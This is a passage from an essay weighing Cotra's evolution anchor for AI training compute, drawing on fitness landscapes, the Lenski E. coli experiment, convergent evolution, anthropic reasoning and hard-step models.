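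Engineers can sometimes supply rivals without much extra compute. DeepMind trained AlphaStar against a league of other versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. But StarCraft came with rules, a map and a winning condition, and no one knows what game would reward general intelligence. Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP already counts the neurons of predators, prey and rivals. The need for rivals is therefore a reason to expect a directed search to save less compute, but it doesn't by itself push the requirement above her total.

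### Measuring selection for cognition

Biologists have measured some of what the wasted-effort argument relies on. In 2005 Rasmus Nielsen and colleagues compared more than 13,000 genes in humans and chimpanzees. They found the clearest signs of selection in genes involved in immunity, the senses and sperm production, and little or none in genes most active in the brain. In 2016 David Enard and colleagues estimated that viruses drove about 30% of the adaptive changes in human proteins shared with other mammals. Both results support Shulman and Bostrom's remark about parasites.

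Neither gives the share of selection that acted on cognition. Comparisons of proteins miss changes in when and where a gene is active, which may account for much of the brain's evolution. Many genes also affect several organs. If a mutation improves energy supply to both muscles and neurons, there may be no right answer to how much of its spread counts as selection for intelligence.

In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled how a human mother's energy supports a growing brain. In the version that best matched real brain and body sizes, 60% of the increase in human brain size was due to ecological problems such as finding food, 30% to cooperation and 10% to competition between groups. These percentages are shares of the selection pressure on brain size, and don't measure how strong it was compared with selection on everything else. Biologists also dispute the causes. Robin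 Dunbar attributes large primate brains to life in large groups, but Alex DeCasien and colleagues found in 2017 that diet predicts brain size better across primate species.

The correlation in the breeding model is easier to measure, at least in living animals. Researchers can test wild animals' ability to learn or solve problems and then count their young. Ella Cole and colleagues did this with great tits and reported in 2012 that females that solved a food puzzle laid more eggs but were more likely to desert their nests, and had no clear advantage overall. If similar studies of many species found correlations between 0.03 and 0.3, perfectly directed selection would be about 3 to 30 times as fast as natural selection in those species today. Biologists can't run these tests on animals from 500 million years ago, and a puzzle that great tits can solve may not measure the ability that engineers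 need.

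## Fitness landscapes and the difficulty of the search

A breeder who could measure intelligence perfectly would still need improvements to choose from. If each improvement is one mutation away from the last, selection can accumulate them. If the next one requires several mutations that are useless or harmful on their own, a population may go without it indefinitely. Biologists describe this difference using fitness landscapes. Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP does not indicate which kind of landscape evolution faced.

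### Two mutations that help only together

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured every possible genotype as a place on a map, with its fitness as the height of the ground. Genotypes that differ by one mutation are neighbours. Selection tends to move a population uphill until it reaches a peak, where any one mutation would lower fitness. That peak may be much lower than others.

Suppose that in an asexual species, the old versions of two genes give an animal a fitness of 1.00. Changing either gene alone lowers fitness to 0.98, but changing both raises it to 1.05. Selection removes animals with only one of the mutations, so the population stays on the lower peak, separated from the higher one by a valley. Biologists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, where epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on other genes.

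The population can still cross the valley if the second mutation occurs in an individual that already carries the first. If each gene mutates once in 10^8 births and about one individual in a million carries the first mutation, a double mutant appears about once in 10^14 births. That is about once every 10,000 generations in a population of 10^10 bacteria, and once every ten billion generations in a population of 10,000 animals. About nine in ten double mutants would die out by chance. Wright thought small, partly isolated groups might cross valleys more easily, because drift can spread a slightly harmful mutation to every member of a very small group.

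### Tuning the number of peaks

Stuart Kauffman's NK model lets researchers set how rugged, or many-peaked, a fitness landscape is. A genome has *N* sites, and each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of *K* others. A computer draws the contributions at random, and fitness is their average. When *K* is 0, each site has a best state regardless of the others, so there is one peak and a population can reach it by improving one site at a time. When *K* is *N* − 1, a single mutation changes every site's contribution, so genotypes one mutation apart have unrelated fitnesses.

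A stretch of nine DNA letters has 4^9 = 262,144 possible sequences, each with 27 neighbours that differ by one letter. On the most rugged landscape, a sequence has a 1 in 28 chance of being a peak, meaning fitter than all its neighbours, so there are about 9,400 peaks. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, simulated populations that could move only uphill on NK landscapes of this size. As *K*, which sets the ruggedness, rose from 0 to 8, the share that finished on one of the highest 14% of peaks fell from 100% to 24.8%.

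### More directions than a hillside has

Real hills are a poor guide to fitness landscapes, which have many dimensions. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. A genotype that looks like a peak in two directions may have a way up in a third. According to *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, mathematical models of complex landscapes have many local peaks but many more saddle points, which are higher than their surroundings in some directions and lower in others. A population can leave a saddle point by moving uphill. Even so, the paper concludes that evolution will probably end on a local peak and miss the highest one.

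Much of a landscape may also be flat, because many mutations make no difference to fitness. Genotypes of equal fitness that are connected by single mutations form a neutral network. A population can spread along the network without losing fitness and reach new neighbouring genotypes. *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* describes long periods without improvement, during which a population moves through such a network until one member finds a rare "portal" to higher fitness.

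Biologists have studied neutral networks most closely in RNA, whose molecules fold into shapes. *New structural variation in evolutionary searches of RNA neutral networks* considers molecules 100 letters long, which have 1.6 × 10^60 possible sequences. Nearly every shape can be found within about 20 letter changes of any starting sequence, but some 10^30 sequences lie within that distance, and a laboratory can make only about 10^15 molecules. So a population benefits more from being able to change its sequences without harm than from having every shape nearby.

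The fitness landscape also shifts over time. A colder climate or a faster predator changes the fitness of many genotypes at once. This can turn a peak into a slope and free a population that was stuck there, but it can also make earlier progress useless.

### How search time grows

Computer scientists judge a search by how the time it takes grows with the size of the problem. If the time is polynomial, doubling the length of a genetic sequence multiplies the time by a roughly constant factor, such as four or eight. If it is exponential, each additional letter multiplies the time, so searches for long sequences soon take too long to finish.

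*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) gives formulas for finding a target sequence under different rules. The table applies them to a target of 100 letters, all wrong at the start, assuming that each letter has a 1% chance of mutating per generation and that one organism is tested at a time. The last column uses 10^10 FLOP per test, roughly what a nematode's neurons perform in twelve days by Cotra's figures.

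| What selection rewards | Expected tests | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Every correct letter, in any order | 2,000 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Every correct letter, but only in a fixed order | 40,000 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Only the complete sequence | 1.6 × 10^60 | 1.6 × 10^70 |

A developer with 10^41 FLOP could run 10^31 of these tests, which is far more than enough under the first two rules. Under the third, the chance of success is about one in 10^29. The budget, the target and the compute needed per test are the same in all three cases, so the budget alone can't determine the probability of success.

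Real landscapes lie somewhere between these extremes. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied a target sequence surrounded by a zone of acceptable sequences. All sequences outside the zone are equally fit, so selection can't guide a population towards it, and the population drifts. With four possible letters at each site, a random sequence differs from the target at about three-quarters of its sites. If the zone extends further than that, the expected time for the population to reach it is polynomial, but if the zone is narrower, the expected time is exponential.

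The threshold arises because drift usually leads away from the target. If a sequence is wrong at half its sites, a random mutation has a one-in-two chance of spoiling a correct letter. Its chance of correcting a wrong one is only one in six, because it must hit a wrong letter and change it to the right one of three alternatives. Most populations that start even a few steps outside the zone therefore drift away from it, which makes the expected time exponential.

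Chatterjee and colleagues prove that when a single search takes exponential time and starts far from the target, even a polynomial number of independent searches will almost certainly fail. Sex speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. Most of Cotra's total comes from nematodes in separate species, which amount to independent searches of this kind.

Their proposed solution is to start repeatedly from a point near the target. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and one copy can mutate while the other does the old job. Suppose a new function requires two particular changes in a copied gene of 1,000 letters. Of the 3,000 possible single-letter mutations, two are right at the first step and one at the second, so about one copy in 4.5 million makes both changes in its first two mutations. Almost all the other copies drift away from the target,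 but a steady supply of new ones will find it in polynomial time. The search therefore depends as much on the starting point, and the ability to return to it, as on the landscape.

### What selection can learn from success and failure

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a restricted form of learning. In his model, an organism responds to conditions, such as which proteins are present in a cell, and an ideal rule gives the best response to each combination. Selection depends only on how well organisms do overall, not on which experiences went badly or why. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if evolution can get close to any ideal rule in the class, from any starting point, with a population size and number of generations that are polynomial in the number of conditions.

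One evolvable rule is "make the enzyme only if proteins 1 and 4 are both present". A cell that responds to only one of the two proteins already does better than chance, and mutations can add, remove or swap proteins in its rule. Valiant proved that populations can evolve rules of this kind if all combinations of conditions are equally common.

He also showed that they can't evolve parity rules, such as "make the enzyme if an odd number of proteins in a certain set are present". A cell that uses the wrong set is right exactly half the time, even if the set is off by a single protein. Nearly correct rules do no better than random ones, so selection can't favor them. With 100 proteins there are about 10^30 possible sets. A learner that can examine individual cases can find the right set quickly by solving equations, so the difficulty comes from selection's limited feedback.

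Valiant suggests that complex organisms evolved in stages, each with a target that was evolvable because of a "serendipitous" combination of the environment and earlier results. If he is right, a rerun would need not only the same amount of computation but also environments that kept making the next stage achievable.

Populations can fail to reach a peak even when there are no valleys. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) distinguishes easy landscapes, where a population reaches a local peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where this takes infeasibly long. Some hard landscapes have a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, so a way up always exists, but the one selection follows is enormously long.

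*Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes how to build a fitness landscape that takes very many steps to climb. The method assumes that the fittest available mutation always spreads before another appears. If a landscape with *m* genes takes *k* steps to climb, adding two genes in the right way produces one that takes 2(*k* + 1) steps. Starting with two genes and two steps, four genes take 6 steps, six take 14 and 100 take about 2 × 10^15. Yet if each gene has two versions, the peak of the 100-gene landscape is never more than 100 mutations away.

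In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) proved that some NK landscapes with *K* as low as 2 have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. If a standard assumption in computer science holds, no form of evolution could quickly find a local peak on all of them.

These theorems concern the worst landscapes and don't show that natural ones are typically hard. They also concern reaching a peak, but a population could become intelligent without reaching one. Chatterjee and colleagues, Valiant and Kaznatcheev were writing about evolution, and all published their theorems before Cotra's draft. The theorems imply, for her anchor, that one search's success with a given budget is weak evidence about a search on another landscape or from another starting point. A faithful rerun of evolution would at least start with the same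 organisms in the same surroundings, so its chances depend on how much luck the original needed. A developer who designs new genomes and a new environment loses even that similarity.

### A landscape measured in bacteria

For most of the time since 1932, biologists could only guess what real fitness landscapes looked like. *Empirical fitness landscapes and the predictability of evolution* (de Visser and Krug, 2014) described the landscape as having mostly served as a superficial metaphor, though researchers were beginning to measure real ones. *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) reported one of the largest complete measurements.

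They edited nine letters of an *Escherichia coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks, making nearly all 262,144 possible versions. They grew the bacteria together in six parallel cultures with a low dose of the antibiotic, then compared how common each version was before and after. This gave a fitness estimate for 99.7% of the versions. In 93% of them the enzyme seemed not to work at all.

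The team concentrated on the working versions and their neighbours, 135,178 genotypes in all. These had 514 peaks, 408 of them less fit than the original gene. Reciprocal sign epistasis, the pattern in the two-gene example, occurred in 12.5% of the pairs of mutations. Standard theory would predict that most populations get stuck on low peaks in a landscape this rugged.

Papkou and colleagues simulated a million uphill walks from random starting points, and 76.5% ended on one of the 74 highest peaks, usually after five or six mutations. When they simulated whole populations with competing mutants, 73.1% of them reached one of these peaks. Nearly all the high peaks could be reached from the same huge region of the landscape. The versions of the enzyme on these peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at a critical position, and the genetic code represents these two amino acids with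 similar codons.

Li and Zhang concluded that the high success rate in the *E. coli* experiment is not a general property of fitness landscapes. They repeated the analysis on six measured landscapes, including the full set of versions from that experiment. The probability of reaching the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. In their computer-generated landscapes, this probability fell as ruggedness increased.

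All these landscapes are tiny. Nine letters have so few combinations that a population of 10^8 bacteria could try every one, so even a blind search would succeed. Papkou and colleagues acknowledge that their landscape covers a small segment of one gene and is hard to generalise from. The experiment is good evidence that many peaks need not stop evolution, but it can't show how difficult it was for evolution to find the human brain, which depends on thousands of genes. Even for the enzyme, the result depends on the environment. Two of the mutations found on high peaks also protect the bacteria against a chemically modified form of the antibiotic, while a third doesn't. Populations that had done equally well would therefore have different prospects if the drug changed.

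### How development shapes the search

An embryo's development determines how a mutation in its DNA affects the animal. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart argued in 1998 that development makes useful changes easier to find. If a mutation lengthens a leg bone, for example, muscles, nerves and blood vessels adjust as they grow, so they don't all need matching mutations. A change that might otherwise have required crossing a wide valley on the fitness landscape then takes a single step.

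Brains may have benefited in the same way. In 1995 Pasko Rakic proposed that the cerebral cortex can expand when its founder cells go through extra rounds of division in the embryo. Each extra round doubles the number of founder cells and, he argued, the number of columns of neurons they produce. A small change in timing could therefore add a great deal of cortex, wired by the existing rules. A larger cortex doesn't by itself explain what humans can do with it.

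Evolution also changed the rules of development as it went. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* argues that treating evolution as a search through a fixed space misses that major innovations create new spaces. Its main example is the origin of animals, whose genomes are about twice as large as their ancestors' and contain new types of circuits for switching genes on and off.

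A random change to an ordinary computer program usually breaks it or does nothing. A developer who wanted to evolve brains would need a genetic system in which small changes often produce working variants. Animals inherited much of their genetic system, including the genetic code, from ancestors that lived before Cotra's count begins.

### Lin's missing search space

Lin raised a related objection to Cotra's anchor, which is that nobody knows how to specify the space of brain designs that evolution searched. In a passage quoted by Ahuja and Schmidt, she lists ways in which brains differ from the algorithms of 2020. A brain's network has a more complicated layout, with signals running backwards as well as forwards. The rule that takes a brain from one moment to the next also seems more complicated. And a brain's structure changes during life, whereas developers fix a neural network's structure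 before training begins.

She suggests that researchers first work out how large a space would have to be to include the brains evolution produced, then calculate how much computation various methods would need to search it. Trying every design would give an upper limit, but it would be too high to be useful except for the smallest spaces. For example, 137 independent yes-or-no choices give more than 10^41 combinations, so a computer that spent one operation on each would exceed Cotra's total. A useful limit would have to come from a more efficient method, whose performance would depend on the landscape.

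Ahuja and Schmidt counted Lin's point as a reason to raise the anchor but did not have the expertise to say by how much. The objection is strongest against a literal rerun of evolution. Because evolution produced humans, the designs DNA can build must include a general intelligence, but a space of designs defined by a programmer may not. A developer could avoid defining one by simulating DNA, cells and embryos, but this would take far more computation than simulating neurons. Neuroscientists could weaken the objection by finding out which of the differences Lin lists matter for intelligence, since a search could leave out the rest.

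The objection is weaker if an existing design is good enough, because researchers then don't have to search the space of possible brains. Cotra, as quoted by Ahuja and Schmidt, claims that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying, using the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and an amount of computation between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution. Evidence for this claim has to come from machine learning, because those architectures never evolved.

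### Gradient descent climbs something else

In response to the worry that a search might get stuck, Cotra argues that gradient descent has not run into such barriers so far. In a later update, she pointed to continued progress and the lack of major counterexamples to the view that deep learning scales well. This evidence is relevant, but gradient descent moves across the error surface of a neural network, which differs from a genotype landscape.

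| | Genotype landscape | Error surface |
|---|---|---|
| A point | One genome, from which an organism must develop | One setting of all the parameters in a fixed network |
| Height | Expected offspring, given rivals and surroundings | Error on a task that developers chose |
| A step | A random mutation, which spreads or disappears | A calculated change to all the parameters at once |
| Directions | About 10^10 single-letter changes to a human genome | About 3 × 10^14 parameters in Cotra's central estimate |

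Gradient descent rarely gets stuck, partly because it has so many directions in which to move. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that in large networks most points where the slope is zero are saddle points, and that bad local minima are rare. Developers also choose tasks that reward partial success. When a language model gets slightly better at predicting the next word, its error falls slightly, much as every correct letter counts in the easiest version of the 100-letter search.

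Gradient descent fails on some tasks. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that it has great difficulty learning parity rules, the kind that Valiant had shown evolution cannot learn, because the slope contains almost no information about which set of inputs determines the answer. Nobody has shown that any ability a transformative model needs is like parity, and steady progress on many tasks is a reason to doubt it. But an ability that gives no reward until it is nearly complete could be a barrier.

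The record of gradient descent also bears only indirectly on Lin's objection. A genome specifies how the brain grows and learns, not the strengths of an adult brain's connections, so it is more like a network's architecture and training method than its parameters. In machine learning, researchers do most of the searching among architectures and discard those that train badly. The smooth training of the architectures they keep is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to find a good one.

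## Whether evolution would produce human intelligence again

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is for one run of evolution, and the repeatability premise is that a second run would probably produce human intelligence too. Biologists argued about this long before anyone used evolution to forecast AI, because they wanted to know how much of life's history was luck and whether intelligent life exists on other planets.

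### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and replaying it. He wrote of a million such replays, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again" (quoted in Blount, Lenski and Losos, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, 2018).

The philosopher John Beatty pointed out that Gould described two experiments without clearly distinguishing them. In one, life starts again from identical conditions, so any difference in the outcome comes from chance events such as new mutations. In the other, the starting conditions differ slightly. A developer's rerun would be of the second kind, because nobody could copy the ancient Earth exactly, and chance events would also affect the outcome.

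Epistasis is one reason early accidents can have lasting effects. Without it, later changes would not depend on earlier ones, according to *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*. Because of this dependence, two populations that happened to acquire different early mutations have different prospects.

Two leading evolutionary biologists applied similar reasoning to other planets. In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964), George Gaylord Simpson argued that humans resulted from such a long and particular chain of causes that nothing like them was likely to have evolved elsewhere. In a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan, Ernst Mayr said that only one of perhaps 50 billion species on Earth had developed the kind of intelligence that can build a civilisation. Mayr had helped to show that eyes, by contrast, evolved independently at least 40 times.

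Mayr's argument damages the anchor more than Gould's does, because a developer needs something that can do what humans do, not primates specifically. But one success among 50 billion species doesn't mean the chance was one in 50 billion. Most species were never serious candidates, and close relatives aren't independent trials. Shulman and Bostrom add that the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and every other human species has died out.

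### The case from convergence

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who studied the fossils that inspired Gould's book, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of life. In *Evolution* (2010), he argues that evolution has surprisingly few workable options and is therefore predictable. His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. He finds it at every level from molecules to cognitive processes.

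Frogs in Madagascar and Asia, for example, have independently evolved forms that burrow, live in trees or inhabit fast streams. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have no counterpart in Asia but closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of tropical America. Among the two-legged dinosaurs related to birds, flight evolved at least twice and perhaps four times. Because these fliers all inherited a similar body, Conway Morris also considers how likely that body was to evolve. He notes that an older group of reptiles had already produced animals so like dinosaurs that palaeontologists mistook some for dinosaurs.

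This moves the question to an earlier point in evolution, since those reptiles also shared ancestors with the dinosaurs. Conway Morris accepts that nobody yet knows whether the same principle holds for the major divisions of life, because their origins are so obscure. He was debating evolutionary theory with other biologists, and his argument would support the repeatability premise only if convergence extends to human-level intelligence.

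### One flask out of twelve

Bacteria reproduce fast enough for biologists to replay a little evolution in the laboratory. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. Each lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day a researcher moves a hundredth of the culture to a fresh flask, where it grows through six or seven generations. The team freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

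The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. A mutant that could use it would have a large supply to itself, but none became established until around generation 31,000, when citrate users appeared in one flask. Blount (2012) reports that they became dominant after generation 33,000 and that the population grew several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after 65,000 generations.

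In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested two explanations for the bacteria's ability to use citrate. The ability might need one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that works only in cells with certain earlier mutations. Under the first explanation, bacteria from every stage of the population's history should be equally unlikely to produce citrate users, while under the second, bacteria from later stages should produce them more often.

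According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, the team revived bacteria from 12 points in time, let them evolve again, in some cases for thousands of generations, and then tested them in dishes where citrate was the only food. Among 40 trillion cells, the researchers found only a handful of citrate users. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports none among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the original ancestor or 9 × 10^12 cells from 60 early clones. Later clones were more likely to produce them, so something in the population's history had made citrate use more likely to evolve. The ancestor may still have had some chance of producing them, since finding none in 8.4 × 10^12 cells is consistent with a rate of up to about 4 × 10^-13 per cell.

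Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the first citrate mutation into bacteria from different stages of the experiment. It gave even the original ancestor a slight advantage, but other mutations then available improved growth on glucose more and would have outcompeted it. The population then acquired mutations that made the citrate mutation harmful. It became useful again only after further changes, when other improvements offered less competition.

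In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate and repeatedly obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. An ability that looks like a fluke in one environment can therefore evolve easily in another, which helps a developer who knows what to reward.

One of twelve initially identical populations evolved citrate use after 31,000 generations, but the other eleven failed to do so in twice that time. Someone who saw only the successful flask might therefore wrongly conclude that 31,000 generations are generally enough. If each flask has a one in twelve chance, a researcher would need twelve flasks per success on average, and 27 for a 90% chance of at least one. Because one success in twelve trials is little evidence, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 500 to two in five.

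Conway Morris accepts that the contingency in this experiment is real, but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and in nature *E. coli* can too, using plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. So although citrate use was unlikely to evolve in any one flask, it is common in life as a whole. Biologists can't check whether the same is true of human-level intelligence, because they know of no second example.

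### What tends to repeat

The 2018 review by Blount and colleagues covers many such experiments, along with comparisons of wild species. Populations that start out identical in identical conditions usually gain similar amounts of fitness, but their traits are less alike, and their genetic changes are even less alike. Evolution is also more repeatable in close relatives than in distant ones, perhaps because close relatives share genes and ways of developing.

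Contingency and repetition can occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* also reports frequent contingency, meaning that some mutations were useful only after others had occurred. Losos says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that more examples of convergence, or of its absence, are no longer useful. He thinks biologists should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

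The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both extract grubs from dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses a long, thin finger. The same way of life evolved twice with different anatomy. Similarly, an AI developer needs to produce a certain range of abilities but doesn't need to reproduce the human brain.

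But the review also found that populations that do equally well in the environment where they evolved often differ more in their performance elsewhere. Humans do science and engineering in conditions far from those in which they evolved. A rerun of evolution might therefore produce animals as well adapted to their surroundings as early humans were but much worse at mathematics.

### Crows, octopuses and apes

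Animal cognition is the best evidence of convergence towards intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom point out that octopuses nonetheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and some tool use. The lineages of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from those of humans about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

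Some of these examples are now less clear-cut. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild crows of Betty's species bend twigs when they make tools, so she may have been using a natural habit rather than inventing a solution. Other evidence has grown stronger. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues reported that eight young ravens scored similarly to great apes on a wide range of tests by four months of age.

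Apes are poor evidence of convergence. Chimpanzees and humans shared an ancestor about six million years ago and probably inherited many of their mental abilities from it. But apes do help to show how far other animals are from humans. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared chimpanzees and orangutans with human children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children in tests of space, quantity and cause, but the children scored about twice as high in tests of social learning and communication. The children could not yet read or count well, and human adults learn things that no ape does.

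Convergent evolution has produced memory, flexible problem-solving and some tool use, but nothing close to science. Shulman and Bostrom add that similar behaviour can come from brains that work differently. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but its methods don't extend easily to other tasks. If a crow's brain has a comparable limitation, its independent evolution is weak evidence of how hard it is to evolve a human brain.

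The lineages also share some luck, since they all evolved on the same planet and inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had. Similarly, the wormlike ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans might have had some inconspicuous feature that later allowed brains to become complex. If that feature was a fluke, all three lineages benefited from it.

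### Why one success says so little

Carl Shulman argues in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that human intelligence could be extraordinarily difficult to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. Because of an observation selection effect, every evolved civilisation finds intelligence on its own planet, however hard it is to evolve. If sonar were very hard to evolve, by contrast, most civilisations would find no animals that used it, so Shulman infers from its presence on Earth that it is not extraordinarily difficult to evolve.

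Shulman and Bostrom contrast two extreme possibilities. In the first, which they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth series of improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence. Someone who chose a planet with life at random and found intelligence there would have overwhelming evidence for the first possibility, but people on Earth did not choose their planet at random.

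### Two ways to reason from being here

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain two leading approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know this setup and learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Everyone is in one of the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails. Your room number is therefore 100 times as likely after heads, and the probability of heads is 100/101.

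Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number makes the odds even.

The two approaches give very different answers about evolution. Under SSA, with evolved civilisations as the reference class, the existence of humans is equally likely whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so it doesn't favour either. This assumes a universe large enough for intelligence to appear somewhere. The observable universe probably has fewer than 10^25 stars, so at odds of one in 10^1000, intelligence would be extremely unlikely to evolve even once within it. Evidence about traits that civilisations don't need still counts. If sonar exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with civilisations, finding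 it on Earth multiplies the odds of 100% over 1% by 100.

SIA favours easy intelligence so strongly that other evidence hardly matters. A universe in which most living planets produce observers contains 10^1000 times as many observers as one in which Hard Intelligence is true, so SIA multiplies the odds of easy intelligence by that amount. Even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, a follower of SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. This advantage does not extend to the hypotheses that make intelligence easiest, because if intelligence appeared quickly everywhere, fewer civilisations would arise late and see no aliens, as ours did.

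The self-indication assumption (SIA) would defend the premise that evolution would produce human intelligence again against the objection that it took extreme luck the first time, but many philosophers dislike settling a question about biology this way. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance to the universe having infinitely many inhabitants should be certain that it does. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the answer depends on evidence from convergence and timing, which Shulman thinks should change people's initial views only moderately.

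### Hard steps and their spacing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared late in the Earth's habitable period, which will end when the ageing Sun makes the planet too hot. Carter saw no reason why the average time needed to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, since the two depend on unrelated processes. If the average were much shorter, humans would probably have appeared when the Earth was younger. He concluded that the average is probably much longer, and that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

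Later versions of his argument divide the history of life into steps. A hard step is a necessary transition with an expected waiting time longer than the planet's habitable period. *Great filter hard step math explained intuitively* gives a reason to expect most steps to be either easy or very hard. Waiting times could differ by many orders of magnitude, so it would be a coincidence if any were close to the planet's lifetime.

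Suppose that *n* hard steps must occur in order, and that each has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. If the planet is habitable for a time *T*, and the expected waiting times τ are all much longer than that, then

chance of completing all the steps ≈ *T*^*n* ÷ (*n*! × τ1 × τ2 × ... × τ*n*)

On the rare planets where all *n* steps happen in time, the steps divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 intervals of equal average length. The last interval runs from the final step to the end of habitability. The steps' expected waiting times affect how many planets complete them all, but not this average spacing.

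The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with five locks that a burglar must open by trial and error within an hour. The locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. In one successful run, the three hardest took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, although the hardest lock takes 100 times as long on average as the third hardest. Making the hardest lock take a million years on average would hardly change the times in successful runs.

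Timing does limit the number of hard steps. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, intelligence appeared after 80% of the available time. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the chance of it appearing that early is 0.8^*n*, where *n* is the number of hard steps. This is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for 20 and less than one in a billion for 100. The timing is therefore very hard to reconcile with hundreds of lucky steps spread through the history of life, but it is compatible with a single enormously improbable step.

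In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare* (2021), Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extended the argument to the dates of several earlier transitions, including the origin of life and of complex cells. They started with broad prior distributions that gave similar weight to waiting times of very different orders of magnitude, then updated them on the transition dates, allowing for the fact that observers exist only on planets where the transitions occurred. They concluded that the expected transition times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

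This result depends heavily on the priors, because the dates provide little information about how difficult each hard step was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that much more conservative priors could reverse it. Evidence that a transition happened several times could also reverse it, as could a good explanation of the long delays that doesn't rely on rare events. They were estimating how common intelligent life is, not how much computation AI needs.

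### Erdil's adjustment

Erdil applied this reasoning to Cotra's anchor in the forum thread *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, where he proposed dividing the compute for one run by the probability that the run succeeds. He worried that nobody could put a useful lower bound on that probability, which might make the resulting limit on compute worthless.

John Schulman, an AI researcher, replied that running many independent searches and choosing the best is much less useful than running a single search for longer. Erdil then calculated the difference using Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand rapidly across space. In this model, such a civilisation arises about once per 10^20 planets. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *T* grows with *T*^*n*, so a run would have to be roughly 10^(20/*n*) times as long for success to be about as likely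 as failure. The Sun's ageing would not limit the length of a simulated run. The table applies this formula to Cotra's total.

| Number of hard steps | Run must be longer by a factor of | Adjusted anchor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 |

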